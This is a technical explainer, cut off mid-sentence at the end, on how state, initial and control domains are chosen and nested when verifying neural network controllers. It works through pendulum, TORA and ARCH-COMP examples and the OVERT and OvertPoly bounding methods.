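# Choosing State and Control Domains When Verifying Neural Network Controllers

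## The closed loop and the four regions a verifier needs

A neural network controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system and sets the system's input. It might turn a car's position and speed into a steering command, or a pendulum's angle into a torque at the pivot. Verifying such a controller means proving that the system it steers avoids dangerous states, or reaches a desired one, from every starting state in some set. Simulation cannot prove this because, as Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) note in *OVERT*, testing can uncover failures but cannot prove that there are none.

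The proofs hold only over bounded regions, so someone has to specify where the system may start, over which states the proof's approximations are valid, and how large the controller's output can get. The word "domain" refers to all of these, although they serve different purposes and a mistake in each has different consequences.

### The pendulum and its controller

Sidrane and colleagues explain their verification algorithm, OVERT, on an inverted pendulum: a mass on a rod, with a motor at the pivot that has to hold the rod upright. The state x consists of two numbers, the angle θ between the rod and the vertical and the angular velocity ω. The *control input* u, the quantity that the controller sets at each step, is the motor's torque. Time advances in steps, and two equations describe each one:

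x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = π(x(t))

Here f is the *plant*, the physical system on its own, and π is the *controller*, also called the policy. Plant and controller together form the *closed-loop system*, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), in which the state alone determines what happens next. For the pendulum, f reads

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + Δτ · ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + Δτ · ( (g/ℓ) · sin θ(t) + u(t)/(mℓ²) )

with mass m, rod length ℓ, gravitational acceleration g and step length Δτ. In their benchmarks Sidrane and colleagues set m = 0.5, ℓ = 0.5, g = 1.0 and Δτ = 0.1, so that the second line becomes ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.2 sin θ(t) + 0.8 u(t). The only nonlinear term in the plant is the sine. The controllers are small networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons and one output, which the researchers trained to imitate a classical linear controller. The neurons apply the ReLU function, max(0,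 z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero.

These equations are a first-order approximation in time of a differential equation. Sidrane and colleagues warn that a discrete-time system and the continuous one behind it are not directly comparable, so a proof about the equations covers the modelled pendulum at times 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but not its motion between those times.

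Other tools can check the network by itself, for instance by proving that its output never exceeds some value over a given set of inputs. Such a proof doesn't show how the pendulum will move. In a closed loop, the network's output at one step affects its input at the next. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls this a fundamental challenge because any looseness in the bounds on the output compounds over time.

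### Reachability queries and overapproximation

A reachability query is for the *reachable set* R(t), which contains every state the system can be in at step t, starting from anywhere in a given initial set. If R(t) shares no states with the unsafe set, the system is safe at step t, and if R(t) lies inside a goal set, the system is certain to be at the goal. In one of the OVERT benchmarks, the query is whether a pendulum that starts with its angle θ between 1 and 1.2 and ω between 0 and 0.2 keeps θ above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps.

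A *backward reachable set* contains all states from which the system, under its controller, can enter a given target set. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a forward set is used to check one specific set of starting states, whereas a backward set shows more generally which starting states guarantee safety and which do not.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, that the exact reachable set is generally intractable to compute for nonlinear plants with neural network controllers. Verifiers therefore compute an *overapproximation*, a simpler set, often a box, that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. If the overapproximation avoids the unsafe region or lies inside the goal, the exact reachable set does too.

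A method is *sound* if, under its stated assumptions, it never reports a property as proved when the property is false for the model. Overapproximation preserves soundness, but an approximation that is merely accurate does not. Sidrane and colleagues point out that a model fitted to data may err in either direction, so a proof about the fitted model does not support any sound claim about the plant it replaces.

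A sound method can fail to prove a true property when its bounds are *conservative*, meaning valid but looser than necessary. On the 25-step pendulum benchmark, OVERT proved the property in 99 seconds, while the NNV tool finished in 483 seconds without proving the same property because its reachable sets had grown too loose. The OVERT researchers ran this comparison themselves and had to add discrete-time support to NNV for it.

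A small example shows where such looseness comes from. Suppose that θ and ω both start in [−1, 1] and, for easy arithmetic, that the controller is π(x) = −(θ + ω), which a ReLU network can represent exactly. Its output over this box runs from −2 to 2. Suppose a verifier keeps only that interval and lets the torque take any value in it at any state. The largest next angular velocity is then 1 + 0.2 sin 1 + 0.8 · 2, or about 2.77, at the state θ = 1, ω = 1 with torque 2. But the controller outputs −2 at that state, so the next angular velocity is actually about −0.43. With the controller substituted into the equation, ω(t+1) equals 0.2 ω + 0.2 sin θ − 0.8 θ, which stays below 0.84 throughout the box.

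If the specification forbids angular velocities above 2, the verifier with the free torque finds a violation that cannot occur in the real system. This is a *spurious counterexample*, a failure that exists only in the overapproximation. Everett notes that some published methods introduce conservatism in this way, by assuming that the network could output its extreme values at every state.

### Why the regions must be bounded

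Verifiers replace curved functions with straight lines because linear constraints are easy to solve. A *linear relaxation* is a pair of linear functions that bound a network or a nonlinear function from below and above over a region, and how tight the bounds can be depends on that region. Over all angles, the only straight lines that never cross the sine curve are horizontal ones, at height 1 or more and at height −1 or less. With those bounds, gravity in the pendulum model could act in either direction at any angle, so no proof about balancing would succeed. Over [−1, 1], sloping lines can follow the curve closely.

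For ReLU the situation is worse, because no straight line lies above it over all real numbers. Such a line would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above the function on the far right and at most 0 to stay above it on the far left. Over an interval [l, h] with l < 0 < h, the line joining the function's values at the two ends is an upper bound, which Li and colleagues give as h(z − l)/(h − l). At z = 0, this line is 0.5 above ReLU for the interval [−1, 1] and 5 above it for [−10, 10]. So the network, like the plant, needs a bounded region, and making that region larger than necessary reduces precision.

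Some verifiers avoid relaxing the network and encode it exactly as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which certain variables may take only whole values. These need bounds too. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, write y = max(0, z) for a neuron with input z between l and h as

y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s),  y ≤ h · s,  s ∈ {0, 1}

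When s = 1, the constraints force y = z, and when s = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The numbers l and h each slacken a constraint that should not bind for the current value of s, so they must be finite and valid bounds on z. If z falls outside [l, h], no value of s satisfies the constraints, so bounds that are too narrow silently exclude real behaviour from the problem.

The solver needs such a pair for every neuron whose sign can change, and the region of input states determines all of these pairs. The pendulum's equations don't specify this region. The pendulum's full state space includes every angle in [−π, π] and every real angular velocity.

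### Four regions called "the domain"

The *initial set* X₀ contains the states from which the system may start. It is part of the verification problem rather than the method, so changing it changes what is being proved.

The *operating domain* D is the bounded region of states over which the proof has to certify the system. The system is expected to remain in D but may leave it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) includes D in its definition of the system and assumes that the controller is defined throughout D. *Polyhedral Enclosures* has no such region in its definition, only initial, goal and unsafe states and a set of disturbances. This difference fits the two methods, since a forward computation starts from X₀ and produces its own regions as it goes, while a backward computation has to search for unknown earlier states, and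 FABRIC confines that search to D.

The *approximation domain* A(t) is the region over which a computed bound on the plant or the network is valid at step t. It is internal to the proof, so someone operating the pendulum doesn't need to know the interval over which a program bounded the sine. However, the proof does not hold for any state outside that interval.

The last region is the *control range* U(t), an interval for each control input that contains every value the network can output over a given set of states. It differs from the *actuator limits*, which are the smallest and largest inputs the hardware can apply. Li and colleagues use actuator limits when they restrict u to [−5, 5] in an example where an optimiser chooses the input. A trained network may well output 7 for a motor that stops at 5. If the model includes the cut-off at 5, the actuator limits are always a valid control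 range, though perhaps a wide one. Without the cut-off in the model, they don't bound the network's output.

In their worked example, Sidrane and colleagues let both pendulum states start in [−1, 1] and the torque lie in [−2, 2]. The box for the states is the initial set, which a user would typically supply. The torque interval serves as the control range. It would normally come from an analysis of the network, but they stipulate it here to keep the example short. They name no operating domain. The approximation domain is a separate region even in this small case, because the lines they print as bounds on the sine have breakpoints from about −1.571 to 1.571 and so cover angles well beyond the initial set.

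### How the regions must nest

Three conditions tie the regions together:

1. X₀ ⊆ D: the initial set lies inside the operating domain.
2. R(t) ⊆ A(t) at every step t from which the proof advances: the approximation domain contains all states reachable at that step.
3. π(A(t)) ⊆ U(t): the control range contains every output of the network over the approximation domain.

If the second and third conditions hold, every state-torque pair that can occur at step t lies where the bounds on f are valid, and the set computed for step t+1 contains the true set. Without these conditions, a verifier can certify a system that fails. In principle, the control range only needs to cover the outputs over R(t), but R(t) is unknown, so the verifier has to use A(t).

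The second condition requires a region that contains the set the verifier is trying to find. Forward methods avoid this apparent circularity by working one step at a time. They take A(0) = X₀, compute an overapproximation of R(1) from it, use that as A(1), and continue. *Concrete* reachability uses only an explicit set at each step. *Symbolic* reachability combines the equations of several steps and computes a set only at the end. It still needs an approximation domain for each step in between, which OVERT obtains from one-step concrete sets.

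The pendulum shows why the regions cannot stay fixed. From θ = 1 and ω = 1, the next angle is 1.1, whatever the torque. An operating domain of [−1, 1] for both states would satisfy the first condition, but the system would leave it after one step. A sine bound computed only for [−1, 1] would then be invalid at the second step, while the printed bound, which extends to about 1.571, would still be valid.

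The verifier also has to update the control range. With the rule π(x) = −(θ + ω) and the free-torque calculation, the states after one step lie in a box of ±1.1 for the angle and ±2.77 for the angular velocity, where the controller's output can reach ±3.87, outside the stipulated interval of [−2, 2]. The tighter calculation, which keeps the torque dependent on the state, gives ±0.84 for the angular velocity and a control range of ±1.94, so [−2, 2] remains valid for another step.

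## Who sets the domain for the states

The pendulum model does not limit the angular velocity, so someone has to choose the bounds. Sidrane and colleagues write that the domain for the states is "typically specified by the user". OVERT needs only the initial set from the user, because it computes a new domain at every later step.

FABRIC also needs D, an operating domain. Akinwande and colleagues assume that D contains the states where one expects the system to remain, and that the controller is defined throughout D.

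The assumption about the controller always holds for a ReLU network, because the network returns a number for any input, including angular velocities that no pendulum will ever have and that no training example came near. The assumption about where the system remains could be false, and the method doesn't test it. Akinwande and colleagues define safety with four formulas about the initial, goal and avoid states, and D appears in none of them. Under these definitions, a backward reachable set can include states anywhere in the space, but the program computes only the part inside D. The safety result therefore depends on the user's expectation that the system stays in D.

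### What can justify a box

Physical limits are the obvious starting point for a state domain, but they may not cover every variable. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the twelve current benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. In one benchmark, a pole is balanced on a cart that runs on a rail, with positions from −0.5 to 0.5. The pole's angle may be any real number, and the benchmark states no physical limit for either velocity, so the hardware bounds only one of the four state variables.

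A physical limit such as the rail can also mislead. The benchmark's equations of motion contain no end stop, so the modelled cart can roll past 0.5. A verifier that confines the position to the rail assumes that the controller never drives the cart into the end, which one would want it to prove.

A sensor's range is a weaker justification for a state's domain than a mechanical stop is. If the pendulum's gyroscope saturates at 5 radians per second, the controller never reads a larger value, which bounds the network's input and therefore its output. But the pendulum can still turn faster, and the bounds on the plant have to hold for its true velocity.

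The requirement to be proved can supply a better-justified domain. Suppose the system has to stay in a box S for a number of steps. The verifier can then bound the plant and the network over S alone. Those bounds are valid while the state is in S, and if the next computed set also lies in S, the same argument applies to the next step. A step that leaves S already violates the requirement, so the bounds don't need to hold outside S. This works only when the requirement is to stay within a set. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, a simple car model has to reach a small box near the origin within 10 seconds, but the requirement doesn't limit the route, so it doesn't supply a domain for the states along the way.

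Requirements can also shape the initial set. In the competition's docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below 0.2 + 2n · d, where d is the distance between the two and n = 0.001027. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocity components start between −0.28 and 0.28. The highest starting speed is 0.396, and the limit at the nearest starting position is 0.403. If the velocity bound were 0.29, some starting states would break the rule at time zero. The designers may not have chosen 0.28 for this reason, but it is the largest two-decimal bound for which every starting state meets the requirement.

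The states covered in training can also set the domain. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021) describe in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* how the competition's pendulum controllers were trained. A classical optimal controller generated trajectories from different initial states, all of which reached the goal in finite time, and the network learned to reproduce the control inputs along them. A box drawn around those trajectories contains all the states the network learned from, so there is good reason to distrust the network outside it. But the network may also behave badly inside the box, since the fit may be poor between the examples. The system may also leave the box, because a network that copies the classical controller imperfectly can steer it to states that the controller never visited.

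Training can also make a region easier to verify. On a robot navigation benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues compare a controller trained on individual states with one trained on whole sets of states. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, proved the property for the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds. Verifying the other controller took 412 seconds and required CORA to split the problem recursively.

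### Boxes chosen for a competition

Most published verification results for neural network controllers apply to a box of states that a benchmark's author chose. The ARCH-COMP participants select their benchmarks in an online forum, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a consensus took some compromises, so the selection may suit some tools better than others. The single pendulum benchmark now starts with an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, but the physics of a pendulum doesn't determine that upper limit.

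Such a choice makes it fair to compare tools if they all use the same box, but they don't always. CORA verified the cart-pole benchmark only after its developers cut each radius of the initial set to 40 per cent of the original, which in four dimensions leaves about 2.6 per cent (0.4⁴) of the volume. The results table gives this entry a tick like the others, with an asterisk beside the benchmark's name.

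If an initial set is split into pieces and every piece passes verification, the original claim holds, because the pieces together cover the set. Proving the claim only for a smaller set leaves the rest of the original set unverified. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from the competition's first edition. The tool Sherlock analysed a cruise-control problem in which the car in front starts somewhere in an interval of length 20. The published reachable sets are for an interval of length 1, but the report notes that one could split the full interval into such pieces and verify each.

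The choice of initial set can determine whether a controller passes verification, as the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark shows. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically of an intruder during the first ten steps, and its initial climb rate takes one of four values. With the pilot always choosing the middle permitted acceleration, CORA proved the property for climb rates of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second but found violations for −25.5 and −28.5. The controller is the same in all four cases, so it would have passed every case if the benchmark had included only the two slower descents.

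Benchmarks with the same name can also have different initial sets. Akinwande and colleagues take their attitude-control problem, which concerns the orientation of a rigid body, from the ARCH-COMP suite. In the competition, each of the six state variables starts in an interval of width 0.01. In the FABRIC version, the intervals have width 0.5 for the three orientation variables and 0.2 for the three rotation rates, which makes the initial set a billion times larger by volume. The first orientation variable starts near −0.75 in the competition and between 4.5 and 5 in FABRIC, so the two sets don't overlap, and a proof for one problem implies nothing about the other.

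### What "verified" covers for TORA

TORA, short for translational oscillations by a rotational actuator, is a cart on a frictionless surface, tied to a wall by a spring. Inside the cart a weighted arm rotates, and the controller can influence the cart only by turning that arm. The state consists of the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ and the arm's angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄. Akinwande and colleagues give these regions:

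D = [−6, 6] × [−6, 6] × [−3.14, 3.14] × [−2, 2]

X₀ = [0.6, 0.7] × [−0.7, −0.6] × [−0.4, −0.3] × [0.5, 0.6]

The initial set X₀ has a volume of 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 and the operating domain D has a volume of 12 · 12 · 6.28 · 4, or about 3,617, so X₀ fills about 3 parts in 100 million of D. Each side of X₀ is between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent as long as the matching side of D, and comparing volumes exaggerates the contrast somewhat because it multiplies these four fractions. The verdict applies to X₀, although D is described as the region over which the system is to be certified.

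The proof covers slightly more than the initial box. If no trajectory from X₀ enters the avoid set in 20 steps, then a state that one of them passes through at step 5 is safe for the remaining 15. The proof therefore covers a thin tube of states, and its guarantee lasts for fewer steps further along the tube. A cart that starts at x₁ = 0.75 is outside X₀, so the proof covers it only if its starting state lies in the tube.

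The guarantee is also short. FABRIC's version runs for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 2 seconds. The competition uses the same initial set with a different requirement and ten times the duration, and that requirement has itself changed over the years:

| Version of TORA | Requirement from the same initial set | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Stay within [−1, 1] | 20 s |
| Johnson and colleagues | Stay within [−2, 2] in all four variables | 20 s |
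| Sasaki and colleagues | Stay within [−2, 2] in all four variables (one of two specifications) | 20 s |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Avoid [−0.2, 0.2] in all four variables, and reach a goal box | 2 s |

In the FABRIC version, the initial set settles the avoid property before the controller does anything. The model's equations for the cart are

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.1 · x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + 0.1 · (−x₁(t) + 0.1 sin x₃(t))

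Without the sine term, each step rotates the point (x₁, x₂) about the origin and moves it slightly outwards. The sine term, the arm's only influence on the cart, shifts the point by at most 0.01 per step, or 0.2 over 20 steps. Every point in the initial set starts at least 0.6 · √2 ≈ 0.85 from the origin, so it is still at least 0.65 away at the end. The avoid set extends only 0.28 from the origin in these two variables, so no controller can bring the system into it.

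A "verified" verdict on this property is correct but gives no information about the network, because the controller can affect the outcome only if (x₁, x₂) starts within about 0.48 of the origin. The initial set contains no such states, although the operating domain does.

The same equations also show that, from the initial set, the system never enters the printed goal box, whichever controller is used. The box requires x₁ to be at least 0.5 and x₂ to be at least −0.5. But x₂ stays negative for all 20 steps, so x₁ only falls, and while x₁ is still above 0.5, x₂ is also falling, from −0.6 or below. I would therefore not read the timings published for this reach property as evidence that the controller reaches the goal. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the appendix.

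### The operational design domain in aviation

In regulated industries, the conditions under which a system is designed to function are called its *operational design domain*. These conditions usually cover more than ranges of state variables and may include weather or the type of airspace. For a proof about a controller, someone has to translate them into intervals for angles and speeds, and can make mistakes in doing so.

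The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly developing a guideline for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning, and their committee presented a draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Under the draft, developers establish requirements for the whole system, and these guide the performance, data quality and development process of the machine-learning part. A state domain would naturally belong among these requirements. The developers would then set it before anyone trains a network, and they would have to defend it as part of their safety case. A verification tool would receive the domain as an input.

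The draft's scope is narrow. Developers must still carry out the usual functional hazard assessment, and they may not use the guideline if that assessment requires an assurance level above C, the middle of aviation's five levels. This excludes functions whose failure would be catastrophic. The first issue of the guideline also covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment. It would cover a pendulum controller trained to imitate an expert, but not the docking controller in ARCH-COMP, which was trained by reinforcement learning.

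In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It aimed to publish the first issue in June 2026 but noted that the schedule could change. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) also invited non-members to comment on the draft until mid-September 2025. A second issue is meant to cover reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE's committee lists June 2027 as the target date for an analysis of the gaps in that area.

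### Leaving the choice to the engineer

The engineer generally has to specify the initial set. A tool might compute every state from which the pendulum recovers, but it can't determine how the operator will release it. The initial set is part of what is being verified, so replacing it with whichever set makes the proof easiest, as with the shrunken cart-pole box, changes the question. The engineer also knows which values occur together. For example, a spacecraft close to its target should be moving slowly, and a plain box of positions and speeds can't express that.

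Setting the operating domain, by contrast, requires the engineer to predict how the closed loop will behave, which is what the verification is supposed to establish. If the prediction is wrong, a proof that relies on it may be wrong too. Knowledge of the task helps less than it seems to, because an engineer may know how a pendulum behaves under a classical controller and still not know where a particular network will send it from an unusual state.

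When the right size for D is uncertain, it is safer to choose a domain that is too large than one that is too small. Akinwande and colleagues point out that D may be far larger than the set of states that matter, which makes their first bounds extremely loose. Their algorithm corrects this by repeatedly shrinking the domain around the set it has just computed, which takes some extra computing time. But the algorithm only removes states, so any states missing from the initial domain never enter the calculation.

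It is better still to check the guess that the system stays in D. A forward analysis already computes a box that contains all reachable states at each step, and comparing that box with D takes one inequality per side. If every box fits inside D, this proves that the system remains in D for those steps. Longer periods require either a certificate that the system never leaves a region or a monitor that checks the state during operation.

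For FABRIC's unicycle, this comparison would already fail at the initial set. The printed operating domain D limits the speed to [−1, 1], but the printed initial speeds range from 1.5 to 1.51. The set of states to avoid includes speeds up to 2, so the limit in D is probably another error in the appendix rather than in the experiments. A program that never compares the initial set with D would run without reporting an error.

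## How the domain shapes the bounds on the dynamics

The pendulum's only nonlinear term is sin θ. A verifier bounds it with straight lines, and the interval for θ determines where those lines lie, how closely they can follow the curve, and where they are valid.

### OVERT's construction

Sidrane and colleagues construct the lines in four steps, and every step depends on the interval [a, b] in which a variable lies.

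The first step rewrites the dynamics, because curves are much easier to bound in one variable than in several. OVERT introduces auxiliary variables until every curved term has a single argument. For example, f = sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z each between 1 and 2, becomes

v₁ = x²,  v₂ = v₁ + y,  v₃ = log z,  v₄ = v₂ − v₃,  f = sin v₄

Only the square, the logarithm and the sine now need bounds, each over its own input interval. The range of each variable follows from the earlier ones: v₁ lies in [1, 4], v₂ in [2, 6], v₃ in [0, 0.69] and v₄ in [1.31, 6]. Three inputs with intervals of width 1 give the sine an input interval of width 4.69. If x could reach 3 instead of 2, v₄ could reach 11, and the bounds on the sine would have to cover more than a full period.

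In the second step, OVERT splits each interval at any point where the curve changes from convex (increasing slope) to concave (decreasing slope). The sine is convex on [−π, 0] and concave on [0, π], so OVERT splits [−1, 1] at 0 but leaves [0.5, 1] whole.

The third step bounds each region with lines. On a convex region, a *secant*, the line through two points of the curve, lies above the curve between those points, and a tangent lies below the curve. On a concave region the two swap roles. OVERT divides the region into n subintervals, uses one line on each, and places the breakpoints xᵢ to minimise the area between the lines and the curve. For secants, this leads to the condition

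f′(xᵢ) = ( f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁) ) / ( xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁ )

At each breakpoint, the slope of the curve must equal the slope of the line joining the breakpoints on either side. For x², this means equal spacing. The best point of contact for a tangent is the middle of the subinterval, because the area under a line is the subinterval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, and a tangent above a concave curve cannot be lower than the curve there. OVERT makes an exception at the two ends of a region, where it forces the bound to meet the curve so that neighbouring regions join without a jump.

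A numerical solver finds the breakpoints and may place them slightly wrong. For secants, these errors affect only the tightness of the bound, because a secant between any two points of a convex curve is a valid upper bound between them.

The last step joins the pieces into one formula. If the bound has height yᵢ at breakpoint xᵢ, then

g(x) = Σ yᵢ βᵢ(x),  βᵢ(x) = max(0, min( (x − xᵢ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), (xᵢ₊₁ − x)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) ))

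Each βᵢ is 1 at its own breakpoint and 0 at the others. At each end of the interval, only one of the two fractions exists. The formula uses only sums, max and min, so the OVERTVerify software can put it into the same mixed-integer program as the ReLU network. OVERT also moves the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small margin to allow for rounding errors.

### Products and logarithms

Because a product of two variables is neither linear nor a function of one variable, OVERT rewrites it using the identity x · y = exp(log x + log y). This identity holds only when x and y are both positive.

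Many systems violate that condition. The unicycle's position changes by its speed times the cosine of its heading, and the benchmark's initial heading is about 2.1 radians, where the cosine is −0.50. The usage example for the OVERT package on Julia Packages, a software directory, also needs a remedy. It bounds sin(x + y) · exp(z) with x in [1, 2] and y in [−1, 1], and at x = 1, y = −1 the sine is zero, so its logarithm is undefined.

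OVERT therefore changes variables first, so that each logarithm acts on the interval [ξ, 1 + ξ], where ξ is a small positive constant. For x in [a, b], the substitution x̂ = ξ + (x − a)/(b − a) has this effect, and the same works for y in [c, d]. Multiplying out gives

x · y = (b − a)(d − c) · x̂ · ŷ + terms linear in x̂ and ŷ

Only x̂ · ŷ still needs the logarithms. The domain's ends a and c set the shift, so a value of x far enough below a would again leave the logarithm undefined. The domain's widths multiply any error in the bounds on x̂ · ŷ, so doubling the width of both intervals quadruples the effect of a given error. Choosing ξ also involves a compromise, because the logarithm is steep near zero and a very small ξ requires more lines there.

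### The width-squared rule

Consider the secant through a curve's points at a and b. At any x between them, the gap between secant and curve is (x − a)(b − x) times half of |f″| at some point of the interval, where the second derivative f″ measures how fast the slope changes. The product (x − a)(b − x) is largest in the middle, where it equals (b − a)²/4. This gives the general rule:

largest gap ≤ (b − a)² · max|f″| / 8

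The same limit applies to a tangent at the midpoint, although its largest gap is at an end of the interval. For x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the largest gap is exactly (b − a)²/4:

| Interval for x | Width | Largest gap between x² and its secant |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 0.25 |
| [−1, 1] | 2 | 1 |
| [−6, 6] | 12 | 36 |

On [−6, 6], the secant of x² is the horizontal line at 36, and the tangent at the midpoint is the horizontal line at 0. Together they give the same bounds for every x in the interval: x² is between 0 and 36.

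More lines can make up for a wide interval. Dividing the interval into n equal parts divides the gap for x² by n², so 12 secants on [−6, 6] bring the gap back to 0.25. To keep the same gap on an interval twice as wide, a verifier needs twice as many lines, and each additional line adds binary variables to the mixed-integer program. Sidrane and colleagues used enough lines to keep the relative error below 2 per cent in all their experiments, and found that the solver was much less sensitive to these variables than to those from the network. Extra lines for one-variable curves therefore take fairly little computation. However, a wider domain also loosens the bounds on the network, and adding lines for the dynamics doesn't tighten those bounds.

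For the sine, the position of the interval matters as well as its width. The largest gap between the sine and the secant below it is about 0.060 on [0, 1] and 0.008 on [0, 0.5]. Halving the width reduces the gap by a factor of more than seven, rather than four, because the sine is nearly straight near zero. On [0.5, 1], which has the same width as [0, 0.5], the gap is 0.021.

How much a gap matters also depends on the coefficient of the curved term. In TORA, the cart with a rotating arm, the arm's angle starts in [−0.4, −0.3], where the rule limits the gap to 0.0005. The FABRIC paper (Akinwande et al.) uses an operating domain of [−3.14, 3.14], over which a single secant on each side of zero leaves a gap of almost 1. But the cart's velocity update multiplies the sine by 0.01, so this gap adds at most 0.01 to the velocity bound at each step.

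### The pendulum's bounds

For the pendulum with θ in [−1, 1], OVERT splits the interval at 0. With two lines on each side, the lower bound on [0, 1] consists of two secants. They meet where cos x = sin 1, at x = 0.571, which is also where a single secant on [0, 1] would be furthest from the sine curve.

The upper bound on [0, 1] consists of the tangents at 0 and at 1, which meet at 0.655. On [−1, 0] the same points apply with their signs reversed, and the upper and lower bounds swap roles. Before OVERT adds its margin, the bounds pass through these points:

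| Bound | Points (θ, height) |
|---|---|
| Upper | (−1, −0.841), (−0.571, −0.540), (0, 0), (0.655, 0.655), (1, 0.841) |
| Lower | (−1, −0.841), (−0.655, −0.655), (0, 0), (0.571, 0.540), (1, 0.841) |

The secants are at most 0.016 away from the sine and the tangents at most 0.046.

The bounds that Sidrane and colleagues print for this example extend beyond the stated interval [−1, 1] and have different breakpoints. The upper bound's breakpoints are at about −1.571, −0.881, 0, 1 and 1.571, which are the points the construction gives for [−π/2, π/2]. On that interval, the condition for the secants becomes cos x = 2/π, which gives x ≈ −0.881, and the tangents at 0 and π/2 meet at x = 1.

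The printed bounds remain valid on [−1, 1] but are looser than the recomputed ones. At θ = 1, where the sine is 0.841, the printed upper bound is 1.01, while the recomputed bound, with the same margin of 0.01, is 0.851. One term of the printed upper bound contains x − 1.0 where the formula requires 1.0 − x. This sign error removes the margin at θ = 0, but the bound still holds everywhere on [−1, 1].

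The sine has a coefficient of 0.2 in the equation for the angular velocity. From θ = 1 and ω = 1 with a torque of 2, the exact next velocity is 2.768. The recomputed bound gives 2.770, and the printed bound gives 2.802. The difference is small for a single step, but such looseness compounds over later steps.

### Outside the interval

Over [−1, 1], the secant gives the bound x² ≤ 1. This bound fails at x = 2, where x² is 4. OVERT's closed formula returns 1.5 at x = 2, which is also too low but looks like an ordinary upper bound.

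A secant bound fails as soon as x leaves the interval, because the line through two points of a convex curve lies above the curve between those points and below it on either side. Raising the bound on x² from 1 to 1.01 extends its validity only to x = 1.005, so the margin for rounding errors provides almost no protection. Tangent bounds can remain valid outside the interval. The tangent to x² at zero gives x² ≥ 0, which is true everywhere, and a tangent to the sine stays valid throughout the concave or convex region in which it touches the curve. Outside the interval, a verifier may therefore have one true bound and one false bound for the same term.

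The pendulum can reach θ = 1.1 after one step, and the sine of that angle is 0.891. The closed formula for the lower bound on the sine was built for [−1, 1] and gives a value above 1 at θ = 1.1, so a solver using it would exclude the pendulum's actual motion.

### When the control range matters

The torque enters the pendulum's equation as 0.8u. This term is linear and needs no approximation, so a wider control range doesn't loosen any bound on the dynamics. A wider range can still enlarge the computed set of next states, as in the earlier free-torque calculation, but bounding the sine with more lines would not reduce this growth.

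Several later tools allow only systems of this kind. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande and colleagues define the next state as x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) · δ, where ε is a disturbance and δ is the step length. The controller's output u(x) is added to F(x), so F depends only on the states. OVERT accepts a general f(x, u), in which the control input can appear inside a nonlinear term.

Suppose a vehicle has a thruster of fixed force and the controller sets its tilt angle u, so that the sideways force is proportional to sin u. The verifier then has to bound the sine over the whole control range. The largest gap between the sideways force and its secant is 0.008 times the thruster's force if the range is [0, 0.5], and 0.060 times if it is [0, 1].

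Products behave similarly. The tightest convex bounds on x · y over the rectangle a ≤ x ≤ b, c ≤ y ≤ d form the *McCormick envelope*, and each bound differs from the product by at most (b − a)(d − c)/4. For example, a car's turning rate is its speed times the curvature of its path. If the speed ranges from 10 to 20 metres per second and the controller can choose any curvature within ±0.1 per metre, the gap can reach 10 · 0.2 / 4 = 0.5 radians per second. If the steering hardware permits ±0.1 but the network's output stays within ±0.02 over the domain, computing the control range from the network cuts the maximum gap to 0.1 radians per second.

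### Bounds in several variables

OVERT rewrites a product as two logarithms and an exponential, each of which needs its own bounding lines. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande and colleagues present OvertPoly, a tool that bounds functions of several variables without using logarithms.

OvertPoly first uses OVERT's method to bound the one-variable parts of the function. The breakpoints along each variable form a grid over the domain, and each grid point has a lower and an upper value. OvertPoly cuts the grid's box-shaped cells into *simplices* (triangles in two dimensions) and interpolates linearly between the values at their corners. The region between the resulting lower and upper surfaces, called a *polyhedral enclosure*, contains the graph of the function over the whole grid.

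OvertPoly bounds the sum of two functions by adding their bounds at each grid point. For a product, it finds the range of each factor in each cell and multiplies the two ranges by interval arithmetic. It then assigns each grid point the loosest bounds from all the cells that touch it, because the interpolation in each of those cells uses that point. This works for factors of either sign, but division requires that the denominator's bounds exclude zero.

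The result can be loose on a coarse grid. Take x · y with both variables in [0, 1] and grid lines at 0, 0.5 and 1. The cell nearest the origin gives the range [0, 0.25] and the opposite cell gives [0.25, 1]. The centre point touches both cells, so its bounds are 0 and 1, although the product there is 0.25. For products of two variables, OvertPoly can use the McCormick envelope instead. On five steps of the unicycle benchmark, this reduced the volume of the final set by 56 per cent but increased the running time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

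Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with OVERTVerify on four benchmarks. The last column shows how much larger OvertPoly's final reachable set was by volume:

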